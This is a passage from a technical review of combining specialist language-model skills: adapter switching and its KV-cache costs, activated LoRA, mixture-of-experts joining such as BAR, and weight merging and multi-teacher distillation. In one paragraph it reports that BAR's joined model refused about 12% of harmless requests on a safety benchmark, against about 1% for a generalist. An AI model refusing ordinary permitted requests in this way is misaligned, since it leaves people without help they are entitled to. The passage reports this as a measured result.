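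The results for tasks that use both notations, in the last column before the total, fit this explanation. If the two steps succeeded independently, self-switching should have passed about 22 of these tasks (37/50 × 30/50 × 50), but it passed 4. The same calculation for the file-type rule gives about 11, close to the 8 it passed. WeAct's adapters should be less prone to such failures because each one trains on the call that ends its stage.

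### Why the adapter trained on both notations failed

The combined adapter passed none of the 200 tasks, but it did not fail for lack of skill in the notations. It did best of all when Ge asked for a single piece of output, with no tools or earlier steps.

| Test | Base model | Matching specialist | Adapter trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fauxjson translations, of 50 | 0 | 23 | 44 |
| Fauxthon program tests, of 500 | 0 | 290 | 360 |

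Training on both notations therefore produced transfer between the two skills rather than interference, but the combined adapter lost general ability. It scored 3.7% on HumanEval+, a test of ordinary Python, compared with 7.3% for the Fauxthon adapter. In the agent runs, it could no longer write ordinary Python or JSON, and its Fauxthon programs followed the notation but did the wrong thing.

The specialists had the same weakness, since the Fauxjson adapter also passed nothing when it stayed active throughout. They were useful in the switching systems because the base model could do the ordinary work. The experiment mainly shows that it is useful to keep the base model available.

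Ge's training data contained no ordinary code, ordinary JSON or tool use, so the combined adapter was not a generalist for the tested tasks. Including such examples would probably have prevented much of the damage. Lee and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a small model on one function-call format, but their student models trained on all the formats avoided it. The training data would need examples of both the ordinary and the invented notation, with instructions specifying which to use. A developer could easily produce the ordinary examples by recording the base model's answers.

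Ge did not train a single adapter on both Python and Fauxthon. Such an adapter might have matched the switching systems. It might also have scored between them and the base model, because the two languages give the same symbols different meanings and a rank-16 adapter would have to learn both. The comparison favours switching, but the generalist it uses is not one a careful developer would build.

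### What a switch costs

Switching adapters adds computation that Ge's counts of output tokens leave out. Each layer of a language model computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that the model uses to find and read earlier text when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache so that the model can generate the next token without processing the whole history again.

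An adapter usually changes the matrices that produce keys and values, and it also changes the representations that deeper layers receive. The keys and values stored under one adapter therefore differ from those another adapter would compute for the same text, so after a switch the server has to process the history again with the new weights.

Frequent adapter switching takes a lot of computation because the server must reprocess almost all of the earlier history at each switch. Suppose an agent's history grows to 60,000 tokens and the agent switches after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000. The server reprocesses 10,000 + 30,000 + 50,000 = 90,000 tokens, one and a half times the full history. If the agent switched every 5,000 tokens, the server would reprocess 330,000 tokens over eleven switches.

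A server can reduce this recomputation by keeping each adapter's cache. If the agent alternates between two adapters at the same three points, the second adapter reads 10,000 tokens at the first switch. At each of the two later switches, the incoming adapter reads only the 20,000 tokens added since it last ran, so the total is 50,000. But the server must store two caches, each about 4 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token history.

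Switching adapters took little time in WeAct. Shi and colleagues timed 50 runs per method on web-research tasks and found that adapter control and cache handling took 2.8% of the time in the prescribed variant and 8.2% in the free one. The share is probably higher in the free variant because the base model writes each load call, so it also has to read the history each time one adapter replaces another. Calls to the model and to outside tools took most of the time. The prescribed variant still finished 20% sooner than the fully fine-tuned model, and the free variant 33% sooner.

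WeAct's short histories leave less text to reprocess after an adapter switch. But replacing an old tool output with a placeholder changes the text, which also invalidates the cache from that point on. An agent that trims its history this way therefore has to redo some of this processing whether or not it switches adapters.

### Reusing the cache with ordinary adapters

The simplest approach is to let the new adapter reuse the old keys and values despite the mismatch. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and two rank-16 adapters. The base model processed all but the last token of the prompt, then an adapter processed that token and generated the answer.

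For a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the wait for the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds. The lower figure excludes the 417 milliseconds the base model took to process the prompt, so the method saves little time with a single adapter. It is useful when several adapters process the same text.

Reusing the cache lowered accuracy on 500 school mathematics problems from 54.4% to 49.8%. With an adapter trained from a different seed, the loss was only 0.8 points. On question answering, reuse made almost no difference with 700 tokens of context but lowered scores by 6.6 points with 2,000 tokens and 4.5 points with 8,000. *ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) measured a larger loss of accuracy, 21%, on a tool-calling benchmark when adapters shared one cache completely.

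A better approximation stores the two parts of each value separately. For an input x, an adapted matrix produces Wx + B(Ax), ignoring the constant that scales the adapter. The base part Wx is long but nearly the same whichever adapter is active, so all adapters can share it. Each adapter keeps its own Ax, which has only as many numbers as the adapter's rank, and the server multiplies it by B when needed. This is still approximate because the adapters change x itself after the first layer, but it reduced the loss from 21% to 1.6% in the ForkKV test.

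*LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) compares several such schemes on agents whose separate planning, action and reflection adapters take turns over one trajectory. The table shows accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks and the total time spent reading text in a 33,700-token run. The base model has 8 billion parameters.

| Treatment of the cache | HotpotQA | ScienceQA | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
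| Separate cache for each adapter | 38.9% | 69.3% | 38.9 s |
| One cache, reused unchanged | 36.4% | 65.2% | 9.1 s |
| Shared base part, separate Ax | 38.6% | 69.2% | 23.9 s |
| Shared base part and shared Ax | 37.9% | 69.1% | 9.2 s |

Giving each adapter its own cache made reading four times slower than sharing one cache, and ran out of memory at 66,400 tokens. Keeping a separate Ax for each adapter preserves accuracy, but a newly loaded adapter still has to pass the old text through the model to compute its Ax. Sharing Ax removes that work and is nearly as accurate, but the adapters must be trained with a common matrix A and differ only in B. A team therefore could not use this method with adapters it had already trained separately.

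### Activated LoRA

An activated LoRA adapter avoids the mismatch instead of tolerating it. It changes the model only after a fixed sequence of tokens, the activation sequence, appears in the text. The adapted matrices then produce

before activation: Wx

after activation: (W + BA)x

Text before the activation sequence has exactly the same keys and values as in the base model, so the adapter can reuse the base model's cache without error. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this reuse into a modified version of vLLM, a widely used serving program. Normally vLLM labels each block of cached text with the name of the adapter that produced it. The modified version omits the name for text before activation, so the base model and all activated adapters can share those blocks.

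But the keys and values for text that an activated adapter writes include the adapter's changes, so the base model or another activated adapter has to reprocess that text. Suppose a different adapter handles each stretch of the 60,000-token run in the earlier example.

| | Three switches | Eleven switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters, no old caches kept | 90,000 tokens re-read | 330,000 tokens re-read |
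| Activated adapters | 50,000 | 55,000 |

With activated adapters, the server reprocesses each stretch of text only once, so the extra computation grows with the length of the history and hardly depends on the number of switches. When the base model does most of the writing and adapters add only brief checks, there is almost no extra computation.

Li and colleagues tested this last case. The base model answered a prompt, and an activated adapter then wrote 16 tokens, as it might when judging the answer. With a 65,000-token prompt, the activated adapter's step was up to 58 times faster than an ordinary adapter's, and its first token appeared over 100 times sooner. With a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of the activated adapter's input was already in the cache, compared with none of the ordinary adapter's.

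A search or writing stage would gain much less. If a stage spends 10 seconds reading its history and 30 seconds writing, removing all the reading makes it only 1.3 times faster. The tests also used random adapters and prompts, so they can measure speed but not quality.

An activated adapter cannot change how the model represents earlier text, so it has less influence on the answer and needs a higher rank. Li and colleagues used rank 32 for activated adapters and 8 for ordinary ones. They cite earlier work in which activated adapters were competitive with ordinary ones but slightly worse on complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs. This kind of cache reuse could solve the main technical problem of self-switching agents, as Ge suggests, but only after the adapters are retrained in the activated form.

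### Serving several adapters at once

When many agents run at the same time, their requests may need different adapters. A server can still process them in one batch if it keeps each adapter's correction separate from the shared matrix W. The corrections add little computation because each adapter is much smaller than W.

Shah and Wagle extend the idea to individual tokens. When an answer mixes text and images, each with its own adapter, their system groups the tokens by adapter and processes them all in one pass through the model. Earlier systems needed a separate pass for each adapter.

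Standard serving programs already support the simpler approach of using different adapters for different requests. Kliukovkin (2026) reviewed 62 research systems and the documentation of the main serving programs in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* Both vLLM and SGLang can load adapters while running, keep recently used ones in memory and batch requests for different adapters. llama.cpp accepts a different adapter for each request but doesn't batch such requests together. At the time of the review, activated LoRA was available in a training library and a modified copy of vLLM, but not in any of the standard programs.

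Many papers report faster serving than vLLM, with gains from a few percent to 57.9 times, but Kliukovkin found that the "vLLM" in these comparisons was at least five different setups. The 57.9 times gain is over a setup that merges adapters into full copies of the model. One system was up to 3 times faster than vLLM's built-in support for several adapters when serving 128 adapters, but only 4% to 12% faster with four. A team with a few adapters therefore has little to gain from specialised batching software, and would do better to look first at how often its agents switch adapters.

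### Switching or calling a specialist subagent

An agent can also pass a subtask to a subagent, a separate run of a model that sees only the instructions written for it and returns its result. The subagent can use a specialist adapter, but that adapter doesn't see the rest of the agent's run, as it would after a switch. Shekar and Krishnan's Adaptive Minds works similarly. The base model keeps control, sends an adapter a short question and continues with the answer, whereas a WeAct adapter takes over the run.

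A subagent has fewer tokens to read than an ordinary adapter that takes over the task. Suppose the history has 30,000 tokens and a search will add 5,000. The adapter has to read the 30,000 tokens before it starts the search. A subagent with a 1,000-token prompt reads only the prompt and the 5,000 search tokens, then returns perhaps 500. The main agent's history grows to about 31,500 tokens instead of 35,000, so later steps also take less computation.

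The prompt or the returned summary may leave out something important. If the search for bus fares finds that one city redrew its fare zones, a 500-token summary may omit this, and the writer would then compare fares for different distances. An adapter that shares the history can still read the original page, unless the software has already trimmed it.

Ge's subagents passed 59 tasks, while the base model alone passed 64. The subagents' successful runs wrote a median of 1,071 tokens, against 834 for self-switching, and their failed runs wrote a median of 36,731, against 797. These medians cover different tasks, because each system passed and failed different ones. They also count only the tokens written, so they omit the re-reading that self-switching requires.

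Lost context is only one possible reason for the subagents' poor results. A subagent has to finish its subtask without help from the base model, and Ge's adapters had lost many of the general skills needed to do this. Specialists trained on whole agent runs could do better in the same role.

In *Macaron-V1*, each adapter keeps its own version of the conversation. After every user turn, the active adapter writes a summary of at most 192 tokens for the others. When the system switches, the new adapter reads these summaries instead of the full record. The system doesn't switch adapters during a chain of tool calls. Choosing an adapter and writing the summary add two short generation steps to every ordinary user turn.

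In tests by Ganz and colleagues, handing over the full history worked well for web research, but a stronger model taking over software repairs did better with only the edited files. A team can test both kinds of handoff on its own tasks before making models re-read the history at every switch.

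## Joining separately trained experts in one mixture-of-experts model

An agent that switches adapters usually has to reprocess its history after each switch. A team can avoid this by putting all the specialists inside one mixture-of-experts model with a per-token router, because the same model then processes the whole history. Morrison and colleagues do this in their method BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), with four specialists for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

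BAR's experts are full sets of feed-forward blocks rather than LoRA adapters. Its results are still relevant to the choice between specialists and a generalist, because each expert learns one domain alongside a frozen copy of the starting model's blocks.

### Two earlier methods

BAR builds on two methods for pretraining. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and continued pretraining one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the copies with the original model, keeping all four feed-forward blocks in each layer as separate experts and averaging the other weights, including attention. They trained the joined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens to teach a router to pick two blocks per token.

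The joined model averaged 47.9 over five groups of benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for a single model trained on the same data. Part of that gain may come from size, because the joined model uses about 11 billion parameters per token and the single model about 7 billion. A mixture of the same shape, whose experts started as identical copies and trained together on the same data, scored 46.3, so training the experts separately added 1.6 points.

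Sukhbaatar and colleagues also observed a form of router collapse. Without a loss term that rewards even use of the experts, the router almost stopped using the code expert. In a shorter version of the training, this lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 27.4 to 19.5, but the score on school mathematics rose from 29.8 to 34.6.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for organisations that cannot share their data. Each organisation trains its own expert beside a frozen copy of a public model's feed-forward blocks, which serves as an anchor. The attention layers are also frozen, so all the experts learn to work with the same surrounding layers. Each expert also learns its own row of router weights, and these rows are stacked to join the experts. Because the organisations' experts were never trained together, each of their rows gets a negative bias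 that makes the router use the public expert more often.

With four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model. A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Before the joined router was trained, FlexOlmo scored 46.7, but only 38.8 if the experts had trained without the anchor.

### How BAR trains and joins its experts

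Morrison and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through pretraining and post-training for chat and instruction following. BAR adds a domain to it in six steps:

1. In every layer, the developer freezes the model's feed-forward block as the anchor and places a second block beside it. This block, the domain expert, starts from the weights the model had before post-training.
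2. The expert goes through mid-training on up to 50 billion tokens of text from its domain. All the shared layers stay frozen.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, also train.
4. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, all the shared layers train, including attention. Only the anchor stays frozen.
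5. The developer puts the anchor and all the domain experts into one model and averages the shared layers, which have drifted apart between the separate runs.
6. The developer freezes everything except the router, a small linear layer in each block, and trains it on 5% of the fine-tuning data, drawn from every domain.

The mathematics and code experts go through all the steps. The tool-use and safety experts skip mid-training and reinforcement learning.

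Each expert's fine-tuning data also has to include general examples. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics expert on mathematics alone, its chat score fell to 15.7 despite the frozen anchor, compared with 40.9 when they mixed in general data.

### Why the shared layers cannot stay frozen

FlexOlmo keeps the shared layers frozen, which works in pretraining. When Morrison and colleagues did the same in post-training, the tool-use expert scored 20.3 on a function-calling benchmark, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. When they let the embedding and output layers train, it scored 46.4. This is probably because function calls use special marker tokens that the starting model has never seen, and their representations cannot change if both layers stay frozen.

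In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat while the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward blocks can hold, while post-training changes behaviour, including which parts of the earlier text the attention layers use. Their evidence that the shared layers must be trained is good, but they did not test whether training the attention layers in particular made the difference.

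Unfreezing the shared layers makes the experts harder to join. A LoRA adapter can keep its own changes to the attention layers, but BAR has only one copy of those layers and has to average four versions. Morrison and colleagues measured almost no loss from this averaging, presumably because the anchor and the late unfreezing keep the versions similar. Averaging whole models that had gone through mid-training without these constraints produced a model that barely worked, with an overall score of 6.5, compared with 36.9 when the models had skipped mid-training.

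### The comparison with generalists

The tests cover 19 benchmarks in seven categories, and the overall score is the average of the category scores. Continued training means training the starting model further on the new domains without mid-training. The two retrained generalists learned all the domains together.

| Category | Starting model | BAR | BTX | Continued training | Retrained, no mid-training | Retrained, with mid-training |
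|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 | 62.1 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 32.1 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 47.9 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
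| Overall | 31.3 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 50.5 |

BAR scored 1.4 points below the full generalist on average across seven categories. Nearly all of that gap comes from code, where BAR scored 9.7 points lower. The differences in the other six categories roughly cancel out.

The generalist outscored the joined model on code because it was better than the code expert itself, which scored 50.4 on its own and 49.9 in the joined model. Transfer from mathematics may have helped the generalist, since the mathematics expert scored 22.1 on code, almost twice the starting model's score. Another possible explanation is that mid-training could update all of the generalist's weights but only the code expert's feed-forward blocks. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

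In safety, BAR leads the full generalist by 3.6 points. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, as later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code damages the safety behaviour that the generalist learned in fine-tuning. BAR's safety expert never goes through that reinforcement learning. However, the size of the lead depends on what counts as safe. One of the five safety benchmarks tests whether a model answers harmless requests. BAR scored 88.0 on it, refusing about 12% of the requests, while the generalist retrained without mid-training scored 98.8, refusing about 1%. BAR beat that generalist on three of the other four benchmarks. Morrison and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the full generalist.

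Chat is BAR's clearest failure. The score fell from 48.9 in the starting model to 38.7, while the retrained generalists lost only about five points. The anchor still contains the starting model's feed-forward blocks unchanged, but this does not preserve the old behaviour when the model adds the outputs of four other experts. The domain experts had already dropped to between 38.1 and 42.5 before joining. One possible cause is that the starting model had been through reinforcement learning on following instructions, while the experts started from weights that had not.

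BTX did better than BAR on mathematics and tool use but much worse on code. BTX trained its experts as independent models, which let them change more but made them harder to combine. The version tested here trained only the router after joining the experts. The original method, by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, also retrained the averaged attention layers, so it might have done better.

BAR leads the generalist without mid-training by only 1.3 points. The joined model's benchmark scores appear in two versions, which average 49.1 and 48.8. This 0.3-point difference is much smaller than the lead, so evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain the lead. Morrison and colleagues report no repeated training runs, however, so variation between runs could. The comparison is also weak evidence about long agent tasks, because only one of the 19 benchmarks tests tool use.

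A similar pattern appears in multi-agent pathfinding, which plans routes for many agents that must not collide. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) joins experts trained on different kinds of map. The best version came from training the router with the experts frozen, then training the whole model with reinforcement learning. It matched a single model on most kinds of map but trailed on average, mainly because it did worse on one kind that was absent from training.

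### Adding and upgrading experts

Morrison and colleagues added the experts one at a time and trained the router again after each addition.

| Experts besides the anchor | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 38.9 |
| + Code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| + Tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
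| + Safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 | 49.1 |

The paper concludes that the experts do not interfere with one another. The category averages mostly support this, but the mathematics average combines a fall on one benchmark with a rise on another. Going from one expert to four lowered the score on MATH, which has competition problems, from 40.0 to 31.6, and raised it on GSM8K, which has easier school problems, from 75.8 to 80.8. The mathematics expert's own blocks did not change, so the loss on MATH must come from the averaged shared layers, the retrained router or the other experts' outputs. Separate LoRA adapters with hard routing would avoid this loss.

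Upgrading one expert improved the joined model in that expert's domain and changed its other scores little. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The joined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category moved by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the joined model's mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2, and the other categories moved by 1.1 points or less. The joined model kept 80% of the code expert's own improvement and 94% of the mathematics expert's.

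### What separate experts save and what they cost

If a team adds four domains one at a time and, after each addition, retrains a generalist on every domain so far, it does 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domain-trainings. Training a separate expert for each domain takes four. For n domains, retraining takes n(n + 1)/2 domain-trainings, which grows quadratically, while separate experts take n. With ten domains, the totals are 55 and 10.

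The saving depends on the domains arriving one by one. A team that has the data for all four at the start can train a generalist once, which takes four domain-trainings. A team that collects several updates before each retraining also saves less by using separate experts.

Each expert also takes more compute to train because it runs beside the anchor. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.33 billion parameters in one full-size expert of FlexOlmo, which uses the same family of model as BAR. A model with one expert has about 7.3 billion parameters, and one with two has 11.6 billion, or 1.6 times as many. If training compute grows in proportion, four separate experts take the equivalent of 6.4 domain-trainings instead of 4. That is still less than 10, but with only two domains, training experts separately no longer saves compute (3.2 against 3).

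The finished model is larger too. With the anchor and four experts, BAR stores five feed-forward blocks per layer, about 24.6 billion parameters in total, or 3.4 times as many as a generalist. It also uses all of them for every token in the main results. Running fewer experts lowers the scores:

| Experts active per token | Overall | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
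| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 |

A good router would need only two experts for a mathematics problem, since the anchor and the mathematics expert together scored 57.9. BAR scored 23.4 with two active experts, which suggests that its router often left out the mathematics expert. BAR therefore works more like a weighted blend of all its specialists than a system that picks the right one.

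Replacing the starting model with a better one also means retraining every expert. Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) point out in *DistMoE* that the router needs examples from all the domains, which is a problem for hospitals or companies that cannot pool their data, though not for a developer that owns all of it. For models that read images and text, *DistMoE* instead adjusts each expert against a shared public expert, using only public data and data from that expert's owner.

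### Smaller experts

Pirchert and colleagues tested whether FlexOlmo's experts need to be full-size. They subtracted the public model's feed-forward weights from each expert's and kept only the largest directions of the difference, turning each expert into a low-rank adapter. With four active experts, a model with six such adapters averaged 47.2 on general benchmarks and used 10.75 billion parameters, while the full-size version averaged 45.5 and used 33.27 billion.

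These results do not show that the adapters kept the experts' skills, because the tests did not include code generation or dedicated mathematics benchmarks. The best rank for the news expert in this model was 1, which barely changes the public model. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing changes that had harmed general ability. The mathematics expert was the exception, scoring slightly lower than its full-size version even at rank 2,048, with 69% of the parameters. An expert that learns from 50 billion tokens of reasoning-heavy text may need more capacity than a small adapter has.

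A newer method stores each expert in even less space. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, start from models specialised by reinforcement learning. For each specialist, they train a soft prompt that makes the frozen starting model imitate it. Each prompt is a sequence of 256 vectors placed before the user's question. They combine specialists by placing the prompts one after another, with no router or joint training. Four prompts raised the average score over four domains from 50.4 to 67.8, compared with 66.6 for the specialists with perfect routing. As with BAR, the gains were not entirely independent. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6, and adding the mathematics prompt then raised it to 68.4.

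## Merging or distilling specialists back into one model

A team can train specialists separately and still release a single generalist. Each group can tune its own specialist without disturbing the others, and the finished model has no router and no adapters to switch. It stays the size of the base model, whereas BAR's joined model stores 3.4 times as many parameters. Static merging combines the specialists' weights arithmetically. Distillation trains a student model to imitate the specialists, which are its teachers. In 2026, several developers of large models reported using distillation to combine specialists.

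### Adding the specialists' weight changes

A static merge adds up the changes that each specialist's training made to the base model:

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ c_k(θ_k − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the base model's weights, θ_k is specialist k's weights, and c_k sets how much of that specialist's change to include. For a LoRA specialist, the change is the product BA multiplied by its scaling constant, so the merge adds several of these scaled products to the frozen weights once.

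Suppose three specialists changed the same weight by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.3. With every c_k equal to 1, the merged model changes it by +0.2, which is half the first specialist's change and opposite in sign to the third's. TIES keeps only the largest changes from each specialist. Where the signs of those changes disagree, it averages the ones whose sign has the larger total, here +0.4 and +0.1, giving +0.25. DARE sets a random share of each specialist's changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate, so the specialists' changes overlap on fewer weights.

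Merged specialists can interfere with each other even when their changes don't collide at any single weight. For an input x from the first specialist's domain, a merged layer computes Wx + Δ₁x + Δ₂x, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two specialists' changes to the weights W. The second specialist never trained on x, so its training did not push Δ₂x towards zero. Later layers then receive inputs that did not occur in either specialist's training. Smaller values of c_k reduce this disturbance but also weaken each specialist's own contribution, as soft routing does.

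Merging works well when the specialists have stayed close to the base model. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train specialists from four base models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For specialists in mathematics, instruction following and database queries, the best merge kept an average of 96.6% of the specialists' gains over the base model. For specialists in three agent environments, it kept 87.9%. The share kept was 99.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87.3% for the smallest one.

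Merging works much less well after heavier training. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one 35-billion-parameter checkpoint, using large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Averaging the checkpoint with the six specialists recovered 24% of their gains, and TIES recovered 42%. The average contains only one-seventh of each specialist's change, which was enough to recover 74% of the gain in business understanding. General reasoning improved only when the weights were close to the specialist's, and the averaged model was worse at it than the starting checkpoint. Merging also failed for WeAct's three research adapters, where the best merge scored lower than a single adapter trained on the whole mixture.

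### One step of multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Distillation adjusts the student through further training, so the student can correct the disturbances that a merge leaves in place. In the on-policy form, the student learns from text that it wrote itself. One step for a research agent runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a prompt, such as the bus-fare question, from the research specialist's data. The prompt therefore carries the label "research".
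2. The student writes a complete trajectory, and the software carries out its searches.
3. The label selects the research specialist as the teacher. The teacher reads the student's trajectory and, at every position where the student wrote a token, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. The program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position, using the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.
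5. It averages this loss over the student's tokens and updates the student's weights. The updated student writes the next trajectories.

If p is the student's probability for a token v and q is the teacher's, the loss at one position is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all possible tokens

Suppose the student has found fares for three of the five Nordic capitals. Its next token can start the answer or another search, and the example treats all other tokens as one.

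| Next token | Student, p | Teacher, q | p ln(p/q) | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.659 | 0.42 |
| Search again | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.254 | 0.47 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |

The loss is 0.405. The last column shows the result of moving the three tokens' scores, from which the model computes its probabilities, one unit down the gradient. This lowers the loss to 0.138 and makes searching again the most likely choice.

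Unlike GRPO, this method corrects the student at every token, even when every attempt fails, and it needs no reward. However, the loss weights each token by the student's own probability. If the student gives a good token a probability of 0.001, that token hardly affects the loss, so the student is slow to learn moves it almost never makes.

The system still routes, but only during training, when the data set supplies the correct label. The finished model needs no label, so a router cannot send a user's request to the wrong specialist. The drawback is that one teacher evaluates the whole trajectory, even if the task also needs another specialist's skill.

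### What developers reported in 2026

Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and Liang and colleagues also cite MiMo-V2-Flash. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on trajectories generated by their specialist models.

Motif Technologies trained *Motif 3* (2026), a 314-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with seven teachers, one each for tool use, professional documents, software engineering, long texts, mathematics, code and science, and chat. Supervised fine-tuning produced the software-engineering teacher, and GRPO on 13 kinds of automatically graded tasks produced the other six. The company chose not to train on all 13 in one run because the graders differ greatly in speed and in how much their scores vary, and because mixing unrelated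 rewards would link problems that otherwise stay separate.

Motif's version of the loss uses only the token the student wrote, with ln(q/p) as that token's advantage. In the example above, starting the answer would get ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, and searching again ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85. On average, this gives the same update as the full loss, but with more noise. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, switching to the sampled token alone lowered recovery by 18.7 points.

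KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent distilled from five experts in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. KwaiKAT chose distillation because merging weights or fine-tuning on one domain after another often improves one domain while making another worse. In long agent runs, the teacher's probabilities become unreliable as the student's trajectory moves away from anything the teacher saw in training. KwaiKAT therefore first fine-tuned the student on the experts' own trajectories. During distillation, it gave less weight to tokens where the student's and teacher's most likely choices differed, and cut off a trajectory's later tokens if the disagreement persisted.

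IQuest Research used both methods to build *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a 320-billion-parameter model for command-line agents. IQuest Research used domain-specialised reinforcement learning and distillation from frozen experts, and merged experts trained for different command-line programs.

Motif Technologies and KwaiKAT compare their finished models with other companies' models but publish no scores for each student against its own teachers. Their results are good evidence that the full pipeline produces a capable model, but readers can't tell from them how much the student lost in distillation or whether one mixed training run would have done as well.

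### On-policy distillation or ordinary fine-tuning

Xie and colleagues tested whether the student has to write the text itself. They tuned each method separately and ran it with three random seeds. The table shows recovery averaged over their four base models. The last column gives the average change from the base model, in points, on tests outside the specialists' domains.

| Method | Mathematics, instructions and databases | Three agent environments | Other tests |
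|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the mixture | 97.8% | 99.4% | −1.1 |
| Best static merge | 96.6% | 87.9% | −2.7 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' successful trajectories | 96.8% | 97.2% | −3.6 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 97.4% | 97.5% | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning and on-policy distillation did equally well within the noise, but distillation used far more compute. With the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation took 383 GPU-hours on the first set of tasks and fine-tuning took 26. On the agent environments, distillation took 416 and fine-tuning took 18. Most of the extra time went into generating the student's trajectories. These figures exclude the time the specialists took to generate the fine-tuning data, so the real gap is smaller for a single run. A team can reuse that data in later runs, while on-policy distillation has to generate new trajectories and run the environments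 each time.

Fine-tuning did this well only with filtered data and a tuned learning rate. Changing the learning rate alone moved its validation score by up to 11.3 points, and keeping only successful trajectories raised recovery by 6.5 to 7.0 points. Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. With both adjustments, fine-tuning came within half a point of distillation in two of them and trailed by 2.8 points in the other two, one of which had originally reported a 34-point lead for distillation.

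The result changes when the teachers are larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% of the gains on the agent environments, while on-policy distillation recovered only 73.3%. But fine-tuning lowered scores on other tests by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A team that needs the student to keep its general abilities might reasonably prefer on-policy distillation.

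### Specialists that have moved far from the base

Plain on-policy distillation recovered only 30% of the gains of Liang and colleagues' six heavily trained specialists. Their own recipe did much better.

| Method | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Average of the checkpoint and the six specialists | 24.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
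| TIES | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, an earlier method that also starts from a merged model | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' recipe | 91.3% |
| The same recipe with a short second stage | 97.0% |

The recipe makes four changes to plain distillation. Liang and colleagues removed each in turn to see how much it contributed.

- **Merged starting point.** The student starts as the average of the checkpoint and the specialists. Without this, recovery was 71.4%.
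- **Selected questions.** Each teacher mainly covers questions that it solved and the original checkpoint did not. With random questions, recovery was 77.4%.
- **Equal weights.** The loss gives every specialist the same influence, however long its answers are. An average over all tokens let the domains with long answers dominate, and recovery was 60.7%.
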